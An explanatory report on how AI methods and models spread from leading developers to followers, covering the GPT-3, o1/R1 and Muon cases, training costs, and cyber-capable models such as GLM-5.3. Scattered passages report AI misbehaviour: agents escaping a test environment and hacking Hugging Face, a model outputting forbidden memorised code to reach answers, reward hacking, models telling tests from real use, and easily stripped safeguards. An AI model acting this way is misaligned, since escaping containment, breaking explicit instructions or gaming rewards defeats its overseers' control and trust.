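# How powerful AI models spread to less careful developers when many compete

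## What is the worry about powerful models spreading?

In discussions of AI, diffusion means the spread of models, methods, data and know-how from one developer to others. The first developer to reach a given ability is the leader for that ability, and developers that reach it later are followers. Most technologies diffuse, and people mostly benefit because prices fall and more people can use and study the technology. Diffusion becomes a safety matter when an ability can do serious damage and developers differ in how well they test and protect what they build.

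Hacking ability drew the most attention in 2026. In April the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release, according to Chmura (2026) in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that both models could build working attacks on software by themselves and that GLM-5.3 came without meaningful safeguards.

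The concern about such cases is a chain of three claims, each of which can be true or false:

1. Methods that one developer has shown to work spread to more developers.
2. Some of those developers take less care than the leaders.
3. Competition makes the careful developers less careful too.

How much there is to worry about depends on whether methods spread, whether newcomers are less careful than the leaders, and whether competition lowers developers' standards. If methods stayed with their inventors, a few companies would have the strongest abilities and everyone else's habits would matter little. If methods spread but the newcomers were as careful as the leaders, something could go wrong at more developers, but would be no more likely at each one. If the newcomers were careless and the leaders kept their standards, the extra damage would be limited to what the followers' weaker models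 could do. On hacking tasks, that limit is not far below the frontier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the best downloadable model of June 2026 four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. Competition can lower standards even among equally careful developers. Two of them may each cut a month of testing because each expects the other to release first.

There is still a case for diffusion. NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, found that widely available models bring less wealthy actors into research, reduce a few large companies' control of the market, and let people use a model without sharing their data with a third party. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by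 MIT Technology Review. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further and argues that government restriction is the greater risk. These are good reasons to want diffusion in general, but they do not settle whether a particular ability, such as breaking into software unaided, is safe to give to everyone at once.

### How developers make a model, and who ends up holding it

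Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, layers of simple connected units that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The finished model's weights store what it has learned, and because they are only a very large set of numbers, anyone who has them can copy them.

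*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, describes several stages of development, two of which matter most for the spread of models. The first is pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and the model picks up broad knowledge from them. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Such computing work is usually called compute, whether it is measured in operations, chip-hours or dollars. Including data and skilled staff, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

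Post-training then refines this base model. The developer may train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can often score mathematics and code, because it can check the answer or run tests on the code. Post-training needs less compute than pre-training, and Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent progress to it.

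For example, Z.ai stated in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had set out to make the model better at finding security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. But its hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai expected, with the largest gains in turning flaws into working attacks. This is one reason why testing matters even to a developer that thinks it knows what it is training for.

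A model's training recipe is the full set of choices behind it (data, design, training method and settings). A follower that learns the recipe still needs the compute to train the model, whereas anyone who obtains the weights has the finished model and needs only the hardware to run it.

Unless the weights are stolen, the developer decides whether outsiders can obtain them. It can keep them on its own computers and let people send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface, as Anthropic does with Claude and OpenAI with ChatGPT. The developer of such a closed model can screen each request, shut down an account, or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The download does not include the developer's filters, and nobody can recall the copies. A downloaded model still has the refusals trained into its weights, but according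 to *Media Monitor*'s summary of an MIT Technology Review report, researchers find it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model until it complies with harmful requests.

Serving a model only from its developer's own computers doesn't guarantee safety either. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The developer of a closed model at least has a chance to notice the attack and respond.

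### What safety practice consists of

Safety practice is what a developer does to prevent harm, whatever it promises in public. It has five parts:

- Tests before release look for dangerous abilities and for weak points in the protections. In 2025 several companies could not rule out, after testing, that their new models would help a novice develop biological weapons, and they added safeguards before release, as Bengio and colleagues record.
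- Safeguards against misuse make a model refuse harmful requests, or block them before they reach it. Z.ai said that it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had built systems to screen risky requests, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.
- Security stops outsiders from stealing the weights and stops a model from reaching beyond the systems on which its developer tests it. When Anthropic tried out GLM-5.3's attacking skills, it used isolated environments and no live systems, as Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports.
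- Monitoring goes on for as long as people use the model. Anthropic runs automated checks on the queries that its closed models receive, looking for hacking and work on biological weapons, and can close the accounts involved.
- Readiness to delay means holding a model back while tests or protections fall short. Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls.

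Z.ai appears twice in this list, but Fasano and colleagues found its safeguards easy to bypass. A developer can have safeguards that don't work, and can do well on one part of care and badly on another. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so developers may miss a dangerous ability even when they look for it. Outsiders learn little about how most companies safeguard and evaluate their models, especially those used only internally. Any ranking of developers by care therefore rests on partial evidence.

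### How weak practice leads to harm

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the risks of AI by cause into misuse, misalignment (a model pursuing aims that conflict with what people wanted) and systemic risks, which arise as AI becomes part of society. They treat races between developers as amplifying all three. When models spread, harm can come through users, the model itself or other developers.

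The most direct worry is misuse by users. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios in simulated networks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. These simulations do not show how the model would fare against a well-defended company. But the lack of refusals does bear on safety practice, because Irregular tested the officially released weights, which any attacker can download.

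A model can also do harm that nobody asked for if its developer has not tested or contained it properly. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to output code it remembered from training, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. This did no damage, but an operator would want to know about it before giving such a model access to real systems.

The most serious accident on record so far happened at a leading developer. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, in the summer of 2026 agents (models set up to act on their own over many steps) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for something worse, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and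 early in 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the abilities for that. The break-in did not meet their definition, but it showed that a well-funded developer can fail to contain its models, and every follower that trains a model of similar strength has to contain it too. The spread of models also helped in this case, because Hugging Face defended itself with open models when it could not get access to sufficiently capable closed ones.

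Pressure on other developers is harder to observe. A hasty release may hurt nobody directly but still lead a more careful company to shorten its testing for fear of losing customers. Bengio and colleagues write that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed before risk management, and Grey and Segerie expect races to push developers to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. Neither measures this effect, and doing so would be difficult because companies have little reason to announce the tests they skipped.

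### Why "less safety-focused", "follower", "Chinese" and "open-weight" are different things

"Follower", "Chinese" and "open-weight" mean different things, and none of them means "careless", but the terms are easy to confuse because all three apply to GLM-5.3. "Follower" refers to timing, "Chinese" to where a company is based, and "open-weight" to how it released a particular model. "Less safety-focused" is a judgement about a developer's practice.

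The less safety-focused developers include US companies as well as Chinese ones. Grey and Segerie reproduce grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, gave in summer 2025 for how well companies had prepared for extreme risks from future systems. The Chinese companies Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) and DeepSeek received an F, and so did the US companies xAI and Meta. xAI and Meta scored slightly above zero and the two Chinese companies exactly zero, but the best grade for any company was Anthropic's D. The grades are more than a year old and concern planning for future systems, so they provide little evidence about the protections on any model now in use.

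A Chinese developer of open-weight models isn't necessarily careless in everything, either. Z.ai publicly gave safety as its reason for holding back weights for two weeks. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory doing so. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, places the previous model's overall abilities level with those of an OpenAI model from half a year earlier. It rates the model's safeguards and security separately, as "mixed", because how far behind a developer is doesn't show how careful it is.

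OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, is American, isn't a typical follower, and runs its leading models on its own computers. Open models also have prominent American advocates, including Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants the United States to develop more of them.

Whether a company is a "follower" also depends on the ability in question. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding software flaws, just above the 83.8 per cent it reported for Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. On turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. CNA noted that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's figures. If they are right, Z.ai had caught up in finding flaws but was still a follower in exploiting them.

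## How does a training recipe spread once one developer has shown that it works?

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Other developers could read how OpenAI had built the model but could not download it. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, traces what they did next by studying GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier did most of the work in 2022, using public papers and exchanges with about 30 experts. A second, much faster case began in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could learn to reason through hard mathematics and programming problems.

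### From GPT-3 to a public copy

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, finished training a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta took much longer to release OPT-175B, which it had built to match GPT-3. That model came out in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. Even then, researchers had to ask Meta for the weights, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of them could get access.

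He counts a model as a replication only if the developer trained it from scratch with the same architecture as the original and it scores within 2 per cent of the original on the same tests. OPT-175B only just qualified, with accuracy about 2 per cent lower on average across 14 tests. In early 2023 he added a note that it was very likely a good deal worse than GPT-3 overall, so the 23-month figure may be too short for a true copy.

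Meta's OPT-175B, a copy of OpenAI's GPT-3, was far cheaper to develop than the original. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Including preliminary experiments and failed attempts, compute cost about $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B, and the core team shrank from 25 people to 11. Much of the saving came from better chips. Meta trained on Nvidia's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient for this work as the V100 that OpenAI used. A developer that waits two years gets this saving even if it learns nothing from the leader. But Meta could also use published methods and free software that OpenAI had lacked.

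The estimates are rough (the 90 per cent range for GPT-3's total runs from $15 million to $130 million), and all nine models belong to one narrow family. Still, they support fairly well the conclusion that a lack of money and skill held most followers back more than ignorance did. Compute was the largest obstacle, followed by engineering expertise. Data cost far less, and most of the ideas were public. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known model of GPT-3's class built in those two years involved a machine-learning company worth more than $10 million. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to build a model of that class without such a company, but its best model used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and performed significantly worse.

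### Four ways for a method or model to spread

Followers did not all get their models in the same way. Cottier distinguishes four mechanisms:

- Open publication, in which the original developer releases the model, code, data or idea, or lets somebody else release it.
- Replication, in the narrow sense above.
- Incremental research, in which a developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and ends up with something as good or better.
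- Multiple discovery, in which two developers arrive at the same idea independently.

Until May 2022, incremental research was the main route. Developers used it to produce nine models of GPT-3's class, including Gopher, but none made the weights widely available. Meta's release of OPT-175B then made open publication the main route, because more people could obtain that model than had ever worked on building one like it. Multiple discovery seems to have mattered little. Cottier guesses that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, with a range of one to 18 months. He left out leaks and espionage because he saw no sign that they had contributed.

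Even when a developer keeps its model closed, others can publish tools, datasets and smaller models that together make it easier to build an equivalent. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. Nvidia and EleutherAI, for example, both helped Meta build OPT-175B, a model like GPT-3, though neither had released such a model itself. Nvidia had released the code it used to train its Megatron language model, and that code became part of the software behind OPT-175B. EleutherAI had failed to match GPT-3, but it had put together a large public collection of text, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B.

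Google and DeepMind are exceptions to the rule that followers lacked money and skill, since they already had the chips, engineers and data. According to Cottier, they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and improved so predictably with size. After seeing GPT-3 succeed, they built Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought their work forward by six months, again with a range of one to 18. He could not tell whether the effect came from the paper, from inside knowledge before it appeared, or from the excitement afterwards. A DeepMind researcher told him that the laboratory had started to scale up its language models before GPT-3, which had added "an organizational push". GPT-3 therefore probably made it easier to fund an idea that DeepMind already had.

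### From o1 to R1 in four months

OpenAI was much less open about o1. When it released the first version in September 2024, it published test scores and explained in general terms that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through a long series of steps before answering. It also said that results kept improving with more training and more time to reason. It did not publish the algorithm or the data, and users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning.

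In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind, R1, with downloadable weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a version of which later appeared in *Nature*, describes the training. R1 had roughly caught up with the December 2024 version of o1 on the problems that its training targeted. It scored 79.8 per cent against o1's 79.2 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, and 97.3 against 96.4 on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. R1 did worse on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.7) and much worse on short factual questions (30.1 against 47.0). The two models were not tested side by side, because DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China and took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports.

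The algorithm behind R1, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), was older than o1. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, using it to train a small model with 7 billion weights and at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. The model's score on the MATH test rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent, a useful gain but too small to make other companies change their plans. A year later DeepSeek applied nearly the same formula to a base model with 671 billion weights and allowed answers of more than 32,000 tokens, later 65,000. The score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

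Between the two papers, DeepSeek moved to a far larger base model and far longer answers, and replaced a learned scoring model with simple rules. OpenAI made its announcement in the middle of that year. The announcement may have convinced DeepSeek that reinforcement learning was worth a much larger effort, just as GPT-3 had encouraged DeepMind. Or DeepSeek may already have been heading in that direction, which would make R1 partly a case of multiple discovery. The only reason DeepSeek gives for its approach is technical. It suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model could discover on its own.

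### How group-relative reinforcement learning works

DeepSeek first used the method on its own, without any human examples, to make an experimental model called R1-Zero. The training repeats four steps:

1. The software takes a question with a known answer and has the model answer it several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question and 32 questions per step.
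2. A program checks each attempt by rule. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. (DeepSeek added a reward for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format.)
3. The software compares each attempt with the others in its group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. The result is the attempt's "advantage".
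4. It then adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Written out, the third step is:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. If the only rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in the version of the formula in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.43. Each right answer then gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. Training therefore moves the weights strongly toward each of the two right answers and weakly away from each of the six wrong ones.

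If the model gets six right and two wrong, the numbers swap, to +0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for each wrong one. The rarer result always counts for more. If the eight attempts are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A developer therefore needs questions that its model gets right only some of the time, and these depend on the base model. This is one reason a follower cannot make up for a weak base model by copying the formula.

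Two further terms keep the fourth step from changing the model too much. The first measures how much more likely an attempt has become under the new weights than under the old ones, and gives no credit for change beyond a set limit. The second penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. Developers have to judge how to use both. In the first reinforcement-learning stage for R1, DeepSeek set the limit so loosely that an attempt could become eleven times as likely before it applied. DeepSeek warned that a tight limit discards much of the signal and a loose one can make training unstable. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, drops the drift penalty.

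The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), judges an attempt by training a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict from a partial answer how well the whole answer will score. That prediction is difficult when the model may change its approach a thousand words later. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, so it needs no second network. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO requires two copies of the model's weights in memory and PPO requires three.

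GRPO is not essential, though. When DeepSeek compared it with PPO on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse with the usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. A rich and experienced laboratory could presumably have got similar results with PPO. GRPO helps developers with fewer chips and less patience for tuning, and many followers are in that position.

The rule-based check matters just as much. DeepSeek avoided learned scoring models for reasoning tasks because a model under long training finds their flaws and exploits them, a problem known as reward hacking. When DeepSeek used a network to score helpfulness, it saw this happen, with rewards rising while performance on programming problems fell. Fixed rules are harder to fool, but they restrict the recipe to tasks with answers that a program can check, so DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs.

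R1-Zero learned a lot from this simple signal. Over 10,400 steps its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of self-checking. But its answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model with a few thousand readable examples, then trained it in further rounds. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that DeepSeek scored answers by rules alone while the model's reasoning skills were still fragile, and introduced learned scores for general helpfulness only once those skills were solid.

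### The reproductions that followed

DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its method, but kept its training data and code private. Other groups began to fill the gap within days. At the University of California, Berkeley, Jiayi Pan and colleagues built TinyZero on a 3-billion-weight base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it on multiplication and a number puzzle called Countdown, and reported that it learned to search for solutions and check them with less than $30 of computing. This reproduced the central effect of R1-Zero on a toy problem, but did not produce a model that reasons well in general.

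Hugging Face started Open-R1, a project to rebuild the missing data and code in public. Its early results were for small models, not a second R1. A group including Stanford researchers made s1 by training an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 worked solutions that a Google model had written. The training took less than half an hour on 16 chips. s1 did well on competition mathematics, but the group had copied the behaviour of a reasoning model without repeating the reinforcement learning that produced it.

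All three projects had tiny budgets because they started from base models that another company had paid to train and then given away. TinyZero's $30 covered only the last step of a long training process, so it isn't comparable to what OpenAI spent on o1.

Use of the method widened quickly after that. DeepSeek's paper had listed software engineering and the use of tools such as search engines among R1's weaknesses. Slow tests had kept DeepSeek from doing much reinforcement learning on software engineering. By March 2025, the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reported on SWE-RL, which combined GRPO with a quick rule that compares a model's software fix with the real one. SWE-RL solved 41.0 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming faults, which was the best result for a medium-sized model. In May, *DeepDiver* (2025) used GRPO to train a model to search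 the web. By January 2026, *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which applies the method to the game of Go, described it as widely used.

GLM-5.3 fits the same pattern. It came out in August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Z.ai attributed all of the model's gains to post-training. A program can often check whether an attack on a test machine has worked, so hacking suits this kind of training, as mathematics does.

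| What the leader showed | What followed | Gap | What followers could learn from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher (DeepMind), December 2020 | 7 months | Method and settings, but no weights |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B (Meta), May 2022 | 23 months | The same |
| o1, September 2024 | R1 (DeepSeek), January 2025 | 4 months | Results and the general approach |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), August 2026 | 4 months | That a model could do it |

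The four gaps measure different things. Gopher was better than GPT-3, R1 matched o1 on some tests, and GLM-5.3 had only partly caught up with Anthropic's models. The order of events also doesn't prove that the followers were reacting to the leaders, since Z.ai may have started its hacking exercises long before April. But the table suggests that followers can be fast even when leaders explain little about their methods. OpenAI published far more about GPT-3 than about o1, and the followers of GPT-3 were slower.

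A better explanation is that the later recipes were cheaper to try. Meta had to pre-train a huge model to copy GPT-3, whereas DeepSeek already had a suitable base model when it turned to R1, as did Z.ai when it made GLM-5.3. DeepSeek reported that training R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 chip-hours in total, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure excludes the cost of the base model, salaries, and the trial runs that DeepSeek did on older chips, using a model with 30 billion weights, before training the full-size one.

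### What a demonstration gives away

When a company demonstrates a new ability, other developers learn that it is achievable. This is most useful to a developer that could already have done the work but wasn't sure that it would pay. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose that a project costs $49 million, Cottier's estimate for GPT-3, and that the managers think it has a one in five chance of working. The project makes sense only if success would be worth more than $245 million. After a competitor succeeds, the managers may raise their estimate to four in five without learning anything technical, and the project then makes sense if success would be worth more than about $61 million.

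A demonstration usually hints at the method too. Other developers could gather from OpenAI's few sentences about o1 that they should try reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, and that more of it would help. They could ignore many rival ideas about how to make a model reason, and they could aim for o1's published scores.

Written details save a modest amount of further effort. Cottier estimates that a developer who knows all the settings of a model like GPT-3 saves about 8 per cent of the compute needed to replicate it. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings instead of searching for its own, which he thinks saved it about a month. The lack of public training code added about two months to EleutherAI's work but only two weeks to Meta's, because Meta had more experienced people. Documents and code seem to help weaker followers most, because stronger ones can work out much of the detail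 once they know what to aim for.

The leader keeps some advantages, including engineering skill, though a follower can partly make up for a lack of skill by spending more. Cottier estimates that replicating GPT-3 in 2022 for about $2 million would have required talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, four people with a combined two years of relevant experience might have managed it, because they could afford to make mistakes.

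A developer can describe its training data without releasing it. DeepSeek describes collecting more than 7,600 problems from two programming-contest websites. The sites do not publish the tests used to judge entries, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write new ones, then filtered them using solutions already known to be right or wrong. Another developer can learn from the paper that this method can work, but still has to collect the problems and make the tests. DeepSeek also built about 800,000 worked examples for a later stage of R1's training, and human annotators checked some of them.

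Knowledge of what failed spreads least. A company has little reason to write up the settings that ruined a training run, so its competitors may ruin their own runs in the same way. How much a follower saves by skipping the leader's experiments depends on how much those experiments cost.

### What secrecy and delay have bought

Leading developers have tried to slow this process by publishing later. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months after it could have been ready, and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. Both seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier believes both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models, but he did not estimate by how much.

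Delaying publication is uncomfortable for a company that suspects its competitors are close behind. An OpenAI employee is quoted as confirming that the company deliberately delayed the GPT-3 paper. The employee thought a few months hardly counted as a delay, and described the worry that a competitor would publish first. OpenAI also wrote the paper so as to avoid hype, but the hype came once people outside the company could try GPT-3 through its programming interface and post the results on Twitter. Selling a model reveals what it can do, even if the company keeps its methods secret.

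OpenAI kept o1's method secret, but within four months DeepSeek had published the method behind its R1 model, which worked about as well. Nobody knows how fast DeepSeek would have been with OpenAI's full recipe, so it is hard to say how much the secrecy slowed it down. The secrecy can't have delayed DeepSeek by much more than four months. It may also have delayed less capable developers, but only until DeepSeek published its method.

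Withholding GPT-3's weights delayed followers for longer. For almost two years, nobody outside a few companies could run a comparable model on their own machines, mainly because training one cost millions of dollars. Cottier wrote that if compute became less of a barrier while models stayed closed, leaders would have to rely more on keeping their ideas secret, and limiting the spread would be harder overall. This is roughly the situation when a follower already has a good base model and can add the new ability for a few hundred thousand dollars.

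Secrecy can also provoke the release that it was meant to prevent. Meta released OPT-175B partly because, it said, restricted access kept researchers from studying how large language models work and fixing their faults. BigScience, an international research project, gave a similar reason in 2022 for publishing the weights of its model BLOOM. A leading developer that keeps a model's existence secret avoids this reaction and keeps competitors from learning that such a model is possible, unless word gets out. But it gives up the customers, investors and recruits that an announcement would bring. Anthropic chose a middle course when it announced Mythos Preview without selling it, but every other developer could learn from the announcement alone that such a model was possible.

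## How much does the cost of experiments decide who adopts a new method?

A developer that hears of a promising method pays for it in stages. It first runs small trials to see whether the method works with its own data and software. It then runs a larger test, because a gain on a small model can vanish on a big one. The last stage is the final run, which produces the model for release. Experiment compute is the compute used in the trials and the larger test. A follower can spend less on it by learning from a leader which ideas to try, but saves nothing on the final run unless the method itself makes training cheaper.

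### How the money divides

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented example. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on computing for research and development. Only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread some research costs over.

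Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same calculation for two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their computing costs when they listed their shares in Hong Kong.

| Company | Period | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
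| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

A company that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai hardly does. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a video model that may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train, and it drops to about 12 per cent without the company's video models. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right because it covers three companies and the estimates have wide margins of error.

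The absolute sums differ far more than the shares. Z.ai spent roughly $190 million on everything except final runs, while OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion. Z.ai evidently didn't repeat all of OpenAI's exploratory work, but the figures don't show how much of it Z.ai copied and how much it did without. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that copying has not removed the followers' experiment costs, and that the leaders also copy, by reading academic papers, studying open models and hiring people from poorer laboratories.

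As an invented example, suppose a leader spends $100 million testing 50 ideas at $2 million each and finds one that works. A follower who knows which idea it was needs only three confirming runs, which cost $6 million. If the final run costs $50 million, the leader spends $150 million in total and the follower spends $56 million. If the final run costs $500 million, the totals are $600 million and $506 million, so the follower saves only about 16 per cent. The follower also saves less if it doesn't know exactly which idea worked. If a rumour narrows the field to ten of the 50, trying them all costs $20 million instead of $6 million.

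OpenAI's 2024 budget looks more like the first case, because final training runs were the smaller share of it. Followers therefore have a strong reason to watch what leaders do, as leaders do to keep their work secret.

### Muon, from a speed contest to large models

Muon shows how fast a method can spread when trials are cheap and the inventors publish everything. It is an optimizer, the part of the training software that decides how to change a model's weights after each batch of examples. For years most developers used an optimizer called AdamW. Keller Jordan, who runs a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, developed Muon with others in 2024. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Muon* that it had improved the contest's speed record by a factor of 1.35, on a model with 124 million weights. They also used it to match the largest version of GPT-2,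 OpenAI's 2019 model, for $175 of compute.

AdamW adjusts each weight separately. Muon treats all the weights that connect one layer to the next as a single matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, and changes the table as a whole:

1. The software keeps a running average, M, of the changes that would have reduced the model's recent errors.
2. Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of M along a set of independent directions. Muon drops Σ and uses UVᵀ, so that every direction has the same strength.
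3. It moves the weights by this amount, multiplied by a step size called the learning rate.

Working out U and V exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates the result with five rounds of matrix multiplication. Each round changes a direction's strength from x to 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. Two directions that start at strengths of 0.995 and 0.0995 end at about 0.70 and 0.71, so faint patterns in the data change the weights about as much as dominant ones. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) finds that, in a simplified setting, Muon makes a model learn common and rare items at a more similar pace.

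In 2024, nobody knew whether Muon would help a large model. When Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried it, the advantage at first shrank as models and data grew. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes two causes. The first was that some weights kept growing until the computer's number format could no longer hold them precisely. Moonshot fixed this with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The second was that the average size of Muon's changes to a matrix of weights equals one divided by the square root of the matrix's longer side, so the changes average 1/32 when that side is 1,024 numbers long but only 1/128 when it is 16,384. Moonshot rescaled the changes to remove this difference and match the typical size of AdamW's changes.

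The second correction also made Muon easier to adopt, because developers could keep the settings they had tuned for AdamW instead of searching for new ones. Liu and colleagues reported that Muon matched AdamW's performance with about 52 per cent of the training compute. They trained a model with 16 billion weights to demonstrate this, and released the model, several partly trained versions and the code. After February 2025, other developers could adopt Muon without repeating Jordan's contest or Moonshot's failed attempts.

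*Dion* (2025) argued in April 2025 that a training run the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, would be slow with Muon, because the existing software made many chips repeat the same calculation. Moonshot then used Muon for the much larger Kimi K2 that year, and Z.ai used it for GLM-4.5. Nvidia later built Muon into its training software. By its own measurements, on a model like Kimi K2, each chip did only about 2 per cent less work on the model per second with Muon than with AdamW. In July 2026, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reported that Muon did as well as AdamW or better in tests on models of 30 billion and 72 billion weights. Muon's results, unlike AdamW's, kept improving when the software processed more examples per step.

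Researchers still dispute how much Muon saves. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimizers on models of 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion weights, carefully tuning each one, including AdamW. The speed-up over AdamW from the best optimizers, Muon among them, fell from 1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 times on the largest. Moonshot's figure is close to 2 times. Part of the gap probably comes from how well each group tuned AdamW, and part may come from the number of examples per step, which is very large at the big developers.

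The dispute over the size of Muon's speed-up hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to try it. On a $50 million final run, a 1.1x speed-up would save about $4.5 million, and the speed-up Moonshot reported would save $24 million. Either sum would pay for many trials on small models.

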